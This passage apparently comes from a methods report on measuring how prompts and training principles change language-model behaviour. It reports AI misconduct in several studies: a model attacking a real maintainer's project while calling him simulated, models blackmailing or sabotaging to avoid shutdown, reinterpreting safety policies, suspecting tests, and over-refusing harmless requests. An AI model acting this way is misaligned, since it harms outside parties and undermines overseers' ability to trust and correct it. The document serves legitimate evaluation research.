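Suppose the airline has 5,000 replies under each prompt and hand-labels a random 200 from each set. Under the old prompt, people will on average find the behavior in 20 of the 200 and the judge will find it in 34, so the correction lowers the judge's rate by 7 points, from 17% to 10%. Under the new prompt, people still find 20 on average but the judge finds 52, so the correction lowers its rate by 16 points, from 26% to 10%. This removes the false effect without anyone having to guess that echoed phrases caused it.

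The hand-labeled replies don't have to be an even sample, provided that the researcher knows each one's chance of selection. Design-based supervised learning replaces the judge's label Ŷᵢ with

Ỹᵢ = Ŷᵢ + (Rᵢ/πᵢ)(Yᵢ − Ŷᵢ)

where Rᵢ is 1 if a person labeled reply *i* and 0 otherwise, πᵢ is the chance that the reply would be selected for hand labeling, and Yᵢ is the hand label. The researcher then analyzes these corrected values in place of the outcomes. A reply with a 1-in-25 chance of selection represents 25 replies, so its correction counts 25 times.

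The price of this correction is lower precision:

| Method | Average effect found (true effect: 0) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 5,000 replies per prompt | 9 points | 0.8 points |
| Hand labels alone, 200 per prompt | 0 points | 3.0 points |
| Judge with full correction | 0 points | 3.8 points |
| Judge with correction, weighted by its quality | 0 points | 2.6 points |

In this example, the full correction is less precise than using the hand labels alone, because the judge makes so many mistakes on a rare behavior. A refinement gives the judge's labels less weight when they are poor, which makes the estimate slightly more precise than hand labels alone. A better judge helps much more. With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.98 under both prompts, the full correction has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

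Baumann and colleagues found the same trade-off in real data. Using 100 human labels alone gave false positives about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% for uncorrected mixtures of human and model labels. Correction methods, including design-based supervised learning, reduced false positives to the intended level but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. A company that wants to avoid acting on false claims about its prompts should accept that trade-off, but finding no effect after correction is weak evidence that a prompt has none.

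All of this assumes that the hand labels are correct. People can also mistake the phrase "To be candid" for candor, and coders who know which prompt produced a reply may see what they expect. Modarressi and colleagues had their expert score the held-out texts before the group labels were available, and the airline can likewise hide the prompt from its coders.

### The feature as the model takes it

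Even a perfect codebook describes only the text, not how the model interprets it. Coders may all agree that an airline's prompt gives a reason, while the model interprets that reason as boilerplate. The model may also infer more from the reason than anyone intended, such as that the airline is unusually careful.

The political scientists Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Devin Caughey study this problem in surveys. Someone who reads that a country is a democracy may also assume that it is rich or friendly, and answer questions about it accordingly. An experiment isolates the effect of believing that the country is a democracy only if the description doesn't change what readers believe about other relevant facts, a condition they call information equivalence. Stating those facts in both versions of the text can help. An airline could state in both prompts how strict the company is, though the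 model may not treat that statement as true.

One such inference, especially important for language models, is that the prompt is a test. A model may suspect this when a prompt contains an elaborate rule and an obvious temptation to break it, and it may then behave better than it otherwise would. If adding a reason for the rule makes the prompt look more like a test, part of the measured effect may be absent in ordinary use.

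In a manipulation check, researchers ask readers what they took from the text. The answers can show whether the intended perception changed and whether others, such as suspicion of being tested, stayed the same. Imai and Nakamura note that asking people about the feature can draw their attention to it and change the outcome, so researchers may ask only after measuring the outcome. With a language model, a researcher can copy the conversation, ask the question in one copy, and let the other continue undisturbed.

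Imai and Nakamura also show how to estimate the effect of a perceived feature. They use the coded feature as an instrumental variable, something that changes the perception but affects the outcome only through it. With the confounding features held constant, the estimate is

effect of the coded feature on the outcome / effect of the coded feature on the perception

Suppose adding a reason lowers rule-breaking by 3 points. When asked whether the airline explained its rule, the model answers yes in 70% of conversations with the reason and 10% without it, a difference of 0.6. The estimated effect of perceiving an explanation is therefore −3/0.6 = −5 points. This estimate applies only to conversations in which the model would perceive an explanation with the reason in the prompt but not without it. The formula needs only the average change in rule-breaking and the average change in the model's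 answers, so the two can be measured on separate copies of the conversations.

Besides separability and random assignment, the method assumes monotonicity and an exclusion restriction. Monotonicity means that adding a reason never makes the model less likely to perceive one, which is usually plausible. The exclusion restriction means that the reason has an effect only through the perception. Imai and Nakamura warn that this restriction may fail because a text can influence people without their noticing. A model's answers may likewise not reflect everything in the prompt that affects it. If 1 of the 3 points came about without the perception, the correct answer would be −2/0.6 ≈ −3.3 points, and the method would overstate the effect by half.

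### The UK institute's replay

The method also requires that a model's answer to a direct question reflect how it understands the situation while working. An investigation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) casts doubt on this. In July 2026, during the institute's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. In its reasoning, the model had described the maintainer as simulated, so an obvious explanation was that it didn't realize the target was real.

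In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by replaying the episode in a simulation. They added up to 16 statements to the summary of earlier work that the model had received. These statements indicated that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the model was on the real internet. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no added statements to all 16. In separate copies, they asked the model about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

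In the manipulation check, the model's answers suggested that the edits had worked. With about four added statements, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But the attack rate did not fall. Even with all 16 statements, the model continued the attack in all 25 replays. This result is compatible with a true rate as low as about 86%, so any reduction was small.

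The original summary used words like "persona" and "sim" for real people and systems. The researchers replaced these with neutral wording in every replay, and the attacks continued, so those words in the summary were not necessary for the behavior. An explicit instruction not to attack, added to the 16 statements, sharply reduced the attacks, to 3 of 25 replays. The other edits only gave the model facts from which it should have concluded that it should not attack.

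Mythos 5 may have recognized that the target was real and proceeded anyway, or its answers may have come from a different reading of the situation than its actions did. When the researchers asked again after each turn, the model called the maintainer simulated more often the longer it worked, although nothing in the evidence supported this. Järviniemi and colleagues interpret the pattern as a form of motivated reasoning, in which the model favors conclusions that let it finish the task. If so, the model's perception of the target is partly a result of its behavior, and dividing one effect by the other would not give the effect of believing that the target is real.

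The results also depended on how the check was worded. Six of seven models often said yes when asked whether an attack would harm a real person, in circumstances where they went on to attack. Only three showed a clear gap between answer and action when asked just whether the maintainer was real. The label "attack" is also broader than it sounds, because it covers preparing for an attack as well as attempting one. Claude Opus 5, which sorted the replays into these categories, was also one of the models under study.

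Measures of whether a model suspects a test can differ just as much. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 mentioned a possible alignment test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. When asked afterward what the exercise was for, it identified such a test 45% of the time. The question may have prompted the idea, or the model may have suspected a test without writing that in its reasoning.

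This uncertainty affects the comparison between models. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, while the later Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. The later Claude models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues are therefore not confident that better alignment explains the improvement, since some or all of it could come from the models recognizing the test.

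## Principles that act through training

In the prompt experiments so far, the model read the text under test just before it replied. A model trained with a principle usually doesn't see that principle when it replies. The principle can affect the reply only through training data that someone wrote or graded using it, which changed the model's weights.

### From a principle to a model's weights

*Institutional AI* (2026) describes how Constitutional AI, the original method of this kind, uses principles at two points. First, a model answers prompts meant to provoke harmful replies and uses the principles to criticize and revise its answers, and developers train a model on the revisions. The new model then writes pairs of answers, and another model picks the better answer in each pair according to one randomly drawn principle. These choices guide reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring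 responses more likely. The random draw would let a researcher estimate how each principle changes the choices, but not how it changes the trained model, because all the choices go into training the same model.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) used constitutions at three stages of training gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. They first trained it on documents Claude had written about a constitution's five rules. Next, gpt-oss-20b answered questions with the constitution in its instructions. They kept the answers that followed the rules, deleted the constitution from the instructions and trained the model on the remaining text, so that it would learn to follow the rules without being shown them. Finally, during reinforcement learning, a Claude model graded new answers against the constitution.

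Training can also spread effects nobody intended. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. ChatGPT offered an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for "playful use of language". During training, OpenAI rewarded responses that suited this personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI later checked, the reward tended to favor responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" over responses to the same task without them. As training went on, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did when that personality was off. OpenAI also found many creature words in the data it used to train GPT-5.5.

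Replies in ChatGPT's Nerdy personality made up 2.5% of all its replies but contained 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per reply as the rest. Users chose the personality, so part of that gap may come from what those users like to talk about. The reward comparison is better evidence because it holds the task fixed. But OpenAI doesn't report retraining the same model without the reward, which would directly test whether the reward caused the goblin mentions.

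### Three effects to keep apart

Suppose the airline trains its own model and wants to know what the principle "Be candid with customers" contributes. Let D(p) be the training data that its pipeline produces with the principle, D(0) the data it produces without it, and Y(d) the rate of candid replies from a model trained on dataset *d*. The airline could measure three things:

- **The effect on the data** is the difference between D(p) and D(0), for example in the share of training replies that are candid.
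- **The effect of the data on the model** is E[Y(d₁)] − E[Y(d₀)], where d₁ and d₀ are two particular datasets and the average is over training seeds.
- **The total effect** is E[Y(D(p))] − E[Y(D(0))], averaged over training seeds and over the different datasets that the pipeline could have produced.

| Experiment | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Generate data with and without the principle, and compare the data | Effect on the data |
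| Train models on two existing datasets | Effect of those data on the model |
| Remove the principle, generate new data and retrain | Total effect of the principle |
| Remove a step such as rewriting, generate new data and retrain | Total effect of the step, including any principle used in it |
| Put the principle in the finished model's prompt | Its effect as a prompt, which is none of the three |

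Measuring the effect on the data takes little compute, because it requires no training. The airline can generate thousands of training replies with and without the principle, and try many wordings of it. But a large change in the data may do little to the model, so this can't replace the other two measurements. The effect on the data is harder to isolate in reinforcement learning, where the model writes the responses that the grader scores, so the data and the weights change together. Grading one fixed set of responses with and without the principle isolates its effect on the grades, but only for the stage of training the responses come from.

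Khursheed and colleagues estimated a total effect when they retrained their model without the constitution's rule against harm. They were testing how well a constitution holds up when later training rewards the opposite behavior, here answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems. After 60 steps of this training, the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests, and models trained on a constitution did so for 60%. The model trained without the harm rule resisted the change about as well as those trained with it. So the rule itself probably didn't slow the change, though another rule might have compensated for its absence, as one line of a prompt can for another. Any extra training of this kind might also have had the same effect.

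Ruling out that last possibility requires a control model that goes through the same training without the principles. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, built one by running almost the same data pipeline twice, once on Claude's constitution and once on a handbook about careful work that contained nothing about values. Each run produced about 18,000 documents. Training on the handbook documents made a small Qwen model easier to trick into harmful replies and less likely to refuse harmless requests. Comparing the constitution-trained model with the original model would therefore mix the effect of the constitution with side effects of the training. Comparing it with the handbook-trained model removes the side effects they share, but still tests all of the constitution's features together.

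### One training run is one observation

All the replies sampled from one trained model count as a single observation of the training that produced it. The earlier formula for wordings applies here, with training runs in place of wordings. Suppose a behavior occurs in 20% of replies and its rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Ten thousand replies from one run give a standard error of 4.0 points, while four runs with 100 replies each give 2.8 points.

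Few researchers measure this variation. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the training seed, which sets the random starting values and the order of the data. The three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same test, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. They had spent weeks interpreting differences between datasets that were smaller than the gap between the highest and lowest of these scores. They calculate that reliably detecting the largest of those differences, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs per condition, and that detecting a difference of 3.2 points would take about 40. These run counts are rough because they depend on a standard deviation estimated from only three runs.

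Other results varied across the three models, but all three reasoned in Greek, which the original model never did in 1,000 attempts. Very few runs are enough to detect an effect that large and stable.

Studies of harmful behavior also find that some results hold across random seeds while others vary. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), which trained each model five times with different seeds, reports that training made every model more harmful, but in the most extreme case the harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models on insecure code, which can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions. Using two seeds per model, they found a significant effect on both seeds for two models and on only one seed for three others. For Llama-3.1-70B, one of those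 three, the estimated effect on a ten-point scale was 0.99 with one seed and 2.06 with the other.

Repeating only the last stage of training doesn't solve the problem. Khursheed and colleagues trained on each constitution once, then repeated only the later training that rewarded harmful answers. Their repeats measure how much the later stage varies, but any chance effects from the first stage carry over into every repeat. The team lists this among the study's limitations.

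A developer who can do only a few training runs can use each one to test several principles. Eight runs could test four principles at once, with each principle present in four of the runs. With a standard deviation of 4.4 points between runs, each principle's average effect would have a standard error of about 3.1 points, compared with 6.2 points if the eight runs were split into four pairs that each tested one principle. The combined design averages each effect over the presence and absence of the other principles, as the coin-flip design does for lines of a prompt.

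### Anthropic's blackmail experiments

Anthropic has published unusually detailed experiments on training with principles. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misconduct such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They tested the model in fictional scenarios that gave it a goal and an unethical way to reach it. Sonnet 4 initially scored 22% on the main measure, the average rate of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

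They first generated scenarios similar to the tests, used another model to discard the responses that took the unethical option, and trained Sonnet 4 on the roughly 10,000 that remained. The rate fell only to 15%, even though every training example showed the desired behavior. Selecting responses with the model that Anthropic used to score replies in ordinary training worked even worse.

They then added a statement of values to the system prompt while generating the responses, and deleted it before training. With the best statement, the rate fell to about 3%. Six of the statements each covered one theme:

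- leaving important decisions to humans
- being transparent
- following established norms
- being honest
- admitting uncertainty
- speaking up against unjust rules

The best statement, called "conglomerate" in the paper, combined all six themes. The paper's text doesn't give separate rates for the other statements. Because the combined statement was both broader and longer, its success doesn't show which themes mattered. The paper also doesn't report any tests that removed one theme at a time.

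The experiment is good evidence that generating the data under this statement made the trained model behave better on these tests. Kutasov and colleagues got similar results when they repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts per dataset, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference. Training on about three times as much data brought the rate down to about 1%.

They go further and conclude that the reasons in the training responses matter more than the actions, because responses generated under the best statement more often discussed the model's ethics and values. That is plausible, but the statement could have changed the data in other ways. It included instructions to be open about uncertainty and to object to unjust rules, which affect what the model does as well as how it explains itself. It may also have changed which scenarios passed the filter. If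 the statement led the model to behave well in difficult scenarios where it would otherwise have misbehaved, those scenarios stayed in the dataset, and matching the number of transcripts wouldn't remove that difference. Responses generated without any statement can also give ethical reasons. In one sample, the model refuses to sabotage a rival system because this "would compromise my integrity".

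A direct test would be to train models on two versions of the same responses, one with the ethical reasoning and one without it, keeping the actions the same. The second version would need filler of the same length in place of the reasoning, to separate the effect of the reasoning from that of response length.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, attributes the fall to 3% to "rewriting the responses" to include deliberation about values. Rewriting a finished response differs from generating a new one under an added prompt. The longer account includes the added statements, so it is more useful for repeating the experiment.

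Another statement, "ruthless", began "You stop at nothing to achieve your goals". It made misconduct more common when used as a prompt, but Kutasov and colleagues report that putting it in front of well-behaved responses during training reduced misconduct more. The same words can have opposite effects in a prompt and in training data, so a developer can't assume that a principle that works in one will work in the other.

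### The rewriting step

A second dataset, "difficult advice", contains conversations in which the user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. It is much less like the tests, in which the model itself faces the dilemma and has to act. Training on 3 million tokens of it gave the same improvement as training on 85 million tokens of the test-like scenarios.

To make these conversations, Claude drafted a user's request, improved it, and answered it with a relevant part of the constitution in the system prompt. A new copy of Claude then rewrote the answer to fit that part better. Misconduct rose to 2% when the requests weren't improved, which was within the margin of error, and to 19% when the answers weren't rewritten, close to Sonnet 4's starting rate. Kutasov and colleagues say the rewriting reduced misconduct 19-fold, which implies a rate of about 1% for the full pipeline.

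This is strong evidence that the rewriting step matters, but it doesn't measure the effect of the constitution. The constitution was also in the prompt when Claude wrote the unrewritten answers, so the 18-point difference is the effect of a second pass, in which Claude could also have made the answers clearer, longer or more specific. Having Claude rewrite the answers without the constitution, or with a handbook like Lowet and Kurzeja's, would show how much of the effect depends on the constitution.

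The unrewritten answers also give a reason not to generalize from the 3% result. Responses written under a statement of values were enough to change the model in the test-like scenarios, but responses written under part of the constitution did little in the advice conversations. The two datasets differ in content, size and prompt text, and any of these could explain the different results.

Kutasov and colleagues don't report repeating these runs with new seeds. If their runs varied as much as the Greek ones, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 6 points. The 18-point effect of rewriting is almost three times that, and the 12-point gap between 15% and 3% is about twice that. The fall from 22% to 15% is less certain. The 3% is probably a little too low because it is the best of several results on the same tests. But the run with more data reached 1%,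 which makes luck an unlikely explanation for the main finding. Luck could more easily have affected the ranking of the individual statements.

The choice of test also affects how the two datasets compare. They look equally good on blackmail and the two other tests. But training on the test-like scenarios didn't improve the model's results on a broader set of automated checks for misconduct, while training on the advice dataset produced the best model on an older version of those checks.

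### Names and stories

Kutasov and colleagues suspected that Sonnet 4 sometimes fell back on what it had learned about AIs from science fiction and other ordinary text before Anthropic trained it to be Claude. In one experiment, they changed the AI's name in the research-sabotage scenario. Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, though it still misbehaved fairly often under the name Claude. They infer that the model behaves worse when it stops acting as the Claude character.

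This experiment varied prompts on a model that was already trained, so it shows that the name matters on that test but not why. In training experiments, the measured effect of a constitution may therefore depend on whether the test calls the AI Claude.

They then tried to change the model's expectations about AIs by training it on fictional stories. Misconduct fell, even though none of the stories targeted the tests. A later set of about 12,000 stories showed AI characters with good "mental health", who set boundaries and handled self-criticism well. Adding these stories to the other training documents reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

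Kutasov and colleagues believe that the psychological themes matter, but they say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked. The extra training might also account for part of the improvement. The stories added about 30 million tokens, and the researchers found elsewhere that larger sets of documents reduced blackmail further. Comparing these stories with equally long ones about kind AIs, without the psychological themes, would address both points.

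### What later training does to a principle

A principle's total effect also depends on the rest of the training, just as a line's effect depends on the rest of the prompt. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) first trained GLM-4.5-Air on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven clauses. They then trained it to choose ships for trade routes, using 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When 2% of the examples favored profit over the charter, that figure was 13%.

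In conversation, both versions of the model knew the charter and endorsed it about equally often. Asking a model about its principles is therefore a poor test of whether they still affect its decisions.

Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. That later training rewarded harmlessness, which the constitution also promoted, so the result doesn't contradict the ship experiment.

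Baines and colleagues also separated the effect of describing a principle from the effect of giving examples of it. Two clauses of the charter appeared in the documents but not in the later training examples. The documents raised compliance with these clauses from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, but only from 26% to 37% in a smaller model. When the researchers replaced the documents that showed the two clauses in action with the same amount of description, the gain shrank in both models, so part of it had come from the examples.

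### Comparing models from different companies

Comparing existing models avoids the expense of training experiments, but the models differ in many ways besides their training on principles. For example, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people in up to 96% of test cases, while every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in none. Anthropic also trained Haiku 4.5 on scenarios like those in the test, so its perfect score is weak evidence of the constitution's effect.

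Zhang, Sleight and colleagues made a much larger comparison in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025). They started with 3,307 values that Claude expresses in conversation and generated more than 300,000 requests that set one value against another. One request was about whether an internet company should charge less in poor areas, which sets social equity against business effectiveness. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded, and Claude Opus 4 scored how strongly each response favored each value on a scale from 0 to 6. The models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 cases. Claude models tended to favor ethical responsibility, while OpenAI's models tended to favor efficiency.

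These are real differences between models, but the study is observational. Nobody assigned the companies' documents at random, and the models also differ in their original training data, their size and their other training. More requests wouldn't solve this problem, because if the treatment is a company's document, the study has at most four treatments.

The five OpenAI models compared were all supposed to follow the same published model spec, yet they disagreed strongly on more than 26,000 requests. Two companies' models could therefore differ just as much for reasons other than their documents.

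Claude Opus 4 refused far more biology requests than Claude Sonnet 4, including a harmless one for a study plan in synthetic biology. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to a separate safety classifier that Anthropic had added to Opus 4. Someone comparing Opus 4 with an OpenAI model on biology might have mistaken the classifier's refusals for an effect of the constitution.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that disagreement between models reveals flaws in the spec. All five OpenAI models broke the spec on 9.7% of the requests where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least. Contradictions in the spec could explain this, and Zhang and colleagues found convincing examples, such as a conflict between assuming good intentions and avoiding harm. But difficult requests could also produce both disagreement and violations, even under a consistent spec. The researchers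 acknowledge they can't conclude that gaps in the spec are the only cause. To find out, OpenAI could rewrite a contradictory passage, retrain several models with each version and see whether the models trained with the rewrite disagree less.

In the study's check of the spec, three leading models judged whether 5,000 responses complied with it, and each pair of judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of the responses. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 48% as problematic, while OpenAI's o3 flagged 36%. If a developer used these models to grade training data, replacing one with the other could change the data substantially even if the spec stayed the same.

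## Do explained reasons work better than bare rules

A developer writing a constitution has to decide how much to explain and how much to simply prescribe. Askell and colleagues favor explanation in Claude's constitution because they expect it to generalize better. The opposing view is that explicit, detailed rules cover more cases and leave less to interpretation. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) connect this dispute to some of the differences between Claude's constitution and OpenAI's model spec. They point out that developers have largely settled such questions by philosophical argument, and they ran experiments to test the questions empirically.

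### The case for each side

Nobody can write a rule for every situation. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models to judges and cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who argued that it is hard to regulate the future because lawmakers don't know which facts will come up and haven't fully decided what they want.

A stated reason can help with both problems. Suppose a passenger asks the airline's chatbot whether it is safe to drive to the airport in a snowstorm. A model given only a rule against discussing the weather may refuse to answer. If it is also told that the rule exists to stop customers from mistaking a remark for an official forecast, it can refer the passenger to the official road warnings. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that a constitution that favors judgment should, in principle, also work better when circumstances later change.

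Critics see this flexibility as the problem. A model given the purpose of the weather rule can also use that purpose to justify breaking it, on the grounds that no customer would mistake this particular remark for a forecast. Values such as fairness are also vague enough that two models could apply them differently. Zhang and colleagues found thousands of cases in which a published spec was contradictory or open to more than one interpretation. More precise wording might have prevented some of them, but each added rule can also contradict existing ones.

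To conclude that constitutions in general should explain their rules, one needs four premises:

1. A writer can add reasons to a constitution without changing anything else that matters.
2. Models trained on the version with reasons misbehave less often in situations unlike their training.
3. This is true for different rules, models and training methods.
4. The improvement comes from the reasons, and not from the added length or from the added discussion of the topic.

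A company that only has to choose between two finished constitutions for one model needs just the second premise. The other premises matter to anyone who wants to write a new constitution.

### Teaching the spec before the examples

Li and colleagues add a stage of training, which they call model spec midtraining, between pretraining on a huge quantity of general text and fine-tuning on examples of good behavior. In this stage, the model learns from synthetic documents that discuss its spec. They reason that examples alone usually fit several principles, and that the documents can teach the model which principle the examples are meant to illustrate.

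They demonstrated this by giving two copies of the small model Llama-3.1-8B different documents before fine-tuning. One set attributed the model's taste in cheese to a preference for affordable things, and the other to a preference for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies in exactly the same way, on conversations in which the assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie.

The first copy preferred more affordable options in art, transportation and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Li and colleagues repeated the training with four seeds. Models trained on the documents without the cheese conversations generalized less well, so the conversations also contributed to the result.

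The fine-tuning was identical, so it can't explain the difference between the two copies. The experiment is therefore good evidence that documents about a model's values can determine what the model learns from an ambiguous example. But it compares one reason with another, so it doesn't show that giving a reason is better than giving none. It also doesn't show whether the explanation itself mattered. Documents that explain a taste for cream cheese by its price have to discuss affordability, which might have made the model favor cheap things even without a link to cheese. Training a third copy on documents that mention a preference for cream cheese and a preference for affordable things, without connecting them, would test this.

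Li and colleagues' next experiment was closer to a real safety problem. They wrote a spec about self-preservation for two larger models, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B. The spec explained how fear of termination can distort judgment and why an agent with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that the ends justify the means, and it drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Each fine-tuning example was a single question and answer, but in the tests the model managed a company's email, discovered that it might be replaced, and could leak data or put an employee in danger.

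Baines and colleagues later re-tested the models that Li and colleagues released. The table shows the average misconduct rate, with the results of the re-test in parentheses.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 68% (67%) | 54% (51%) |
| Fine-tuning only, with written reasoning | 48% (48%) | 14% (14%) |
| Midtraining, then the same fine-tuning | 5% (3%) | 7% (11%) |

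The drops from 68% to 5% and from 54% to 7% include the effect of the fine-tuning. The difference between the last two rows shows the effect of adding midtraining, which is 43 points for Qwen2.5 but only 7 for Qwen3 (about 3 in the re-test). Midtraining clearly made a large difference to Qwen2.5, but most of Qwen3's improvement came from the examples.

The amount of fine-tuning also matters. Li and colleagues varied it from 1,250 to 80,000 examples, using one seed. After midtraining, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer examples to reach the same performance. But when Qwen3 was fine-tuned on enough examples that included written reasoning, its misconduct fell to almost zero with or without midtraining.

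None of these figures compares reasons with rules, because every midtrained model in the table learned from the same explained spec. That spec also addressed the same temptation that the tests create, so documents that discussed an AI's fear of replacement without giving any reasons might have had some of the same effect.

### Three specs with the same five rules

Li and colleagues' third experiment compares reasons with rules, using three specs that share five core rules. One contains only the rules, another adds explanations of the values behind them, and the last divides each rule into many subrules and is as long as the explained version. They used the same amount of training data for each spec, trained both Qwen models with four seeds, and ran the same kind of email tests.

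Both additions reduced misconduct compared with the rules-only spec, which supports each side's main positive claim. Li and colleagues then examined the models' written reasoning for "policy misuse", in which a model reinterprets its safety policy to justify a harmful action.

| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and subrules | 12% | 2% |
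| Rules and explanations | 2% | 0% |

According to Li and colleagues, training on the bare rules introduced this kind of reasoning. This counts against the critics' argument that giving reasons leads models to make excuses, since the models trained without reasons made the most excuses of this kind.

On Qwen2.5, adding explanations lowered policy misuse by 18 points, and adding subrules of the same total length lowered it by 8. Up to 8 of the 18 points could therefore come from something the two additions share, such as length or more detailed discussion of each rule. The other 10 points are the advantage of explanations over subrules. Without the subrule version, the whole fall would have looked like the effect of explanations, as the whole gap did in the constructed example of reasons and prompt length. On Qwen3 the advantage of explanations over subrules is only 2 points, partly because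 the policy misuse rate was already low.

Subrules can themselves affect behavior, so the effect of explanations compared with neutral text could be larger or smaller than 10 points. Testing a version with both explanations and subrules would show whether combining them works better than using either alone.

The explained spec probably differs in other ways. A writer who explains a rule usually describes the harm caused by breaking it and the motives that might tempt someone to break it, and may adopt a more persuasive tone. The email tests contain many such harms and temptations, so familiarity with the topic could account for part of the 10 points.

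Counting only misread policies might favor explanations. A model trained on values could excuse a harmful action by appealing to those values instead of its policy, and the count would not include that excuse. The overall rate of misconduct, which both additions lowered, is a safer measure because it doesn't depend on how a model justifies itself.

The four seeds show how much the results vary when the training is repeated, but each condition still had only one spec. Another writer's explanations of the same five rules might work better or worse. Suppose the misconduct rate varies with a standard deviation of 5 points between specs of the same kind and 4 points between training runs. With one spec per condition and four runs on each, the difference between two kinds of spec has a standard error of

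√(2 × (5² + 4²/4)) ≈ 7.6 points

With four different specs per condition and one run on each, it is

√(2 × (5² + 4²)/4) ≈ 4.5 points

Both designs need eight training runs. Using the four runs on four different specs would therefore be better for testing a claim about explanations in general, though it requires writing the specs and generating new documents for each.

### Do more detailed rules help?

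Li and colleagues' subrules are evidence for the view that detail improves coverage. Older research gives that view more qualified support.

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested an approach that relies almost entirely on the model's judgment. They used Constitutional AI to train a preference model, which scores responses, on a single principle that amounted to "do what's best for humanity". They trained another on four principles for each of five specific traits, such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation.

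The general principle discouraged these traits almost as well as the specific principles did, even though the tests covered the traits the specific principles targeted. Crowdworkers also judged a chatbot trained with the general principle to be nearly as harmless as one trained on a more conventional constitution. But Kundu and colleagues concluded that detailed principles still gave finer control over particular harms. They also saw a drawback in leaving important moral questions to an opaque model, which is the critics' worry about interpretation.

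This result doesn't settle whether explained rules work better, because "do what's best for humanity" is general but unexplained. Generality and explanation are separate features, since a constitution can also explain a very specific rule, and a study that varies only one can't measure the effect of the other. Kundu and colleagues also found that recognizing many of the traits required a large model, so a small model might do worse with a general principle than with a detailed list.

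Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested in *C3AI* whether a shorter list of principles could replace a longer one. They fine-tuned one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model using 58 principles from an earlier Anthropic constitution, and another using 15 of them, chosen to be stable and not redundant.

| Test | No constitution | 58 principles | 15 principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting jailbreaks (higher is better) | 0.447 | 0.580 | 0.679 |
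| Refusing misuse (higher is better) | 0.493 | 0.700 | 0.688 |
| Excessive caution (lower is better) | 0.560 | 0.420 | 0.390 |

The list of 15 principles did about as well as the list of 58 on two tests and better on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, so a longer list isn't automatically better. But the lists also differed in how their principles were chosen and how much training each principle received. If each of the 11,230 training conversations used one principle, each of the 15 guided about 750 conversations, compared with about 190 for each of the 58. Training a model on 15 randomly chosen principles would help separate the effect of a short list from the effect of a well-chosen one. Only one model was trained on each list, so the difference on jailbreaks could also partly reflect chance in training.

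Kyrychenko and colleagues also studied whether principles work better when they are worded positively ("Choose the response that is most reliable") or negatively ("least unreliable"). They had a language model choose between pairs of responses according to each of 185 principles, and compared its choices with those of people. The odds that the model's choice matched the human choice were 27% higher with positive principles. Since the average match rate was 57.8%, that is a difference of about six percentage points.

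After fine-tuning, the pattern seemed to reverse. Compared with the original model, the model trained on 58 principles did best on mostly negative principles (eight of the top ten) and worst on mostly positive ones (eight of the bottom ten). Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that models follow specific prohibitions more easily than abstract ideals.

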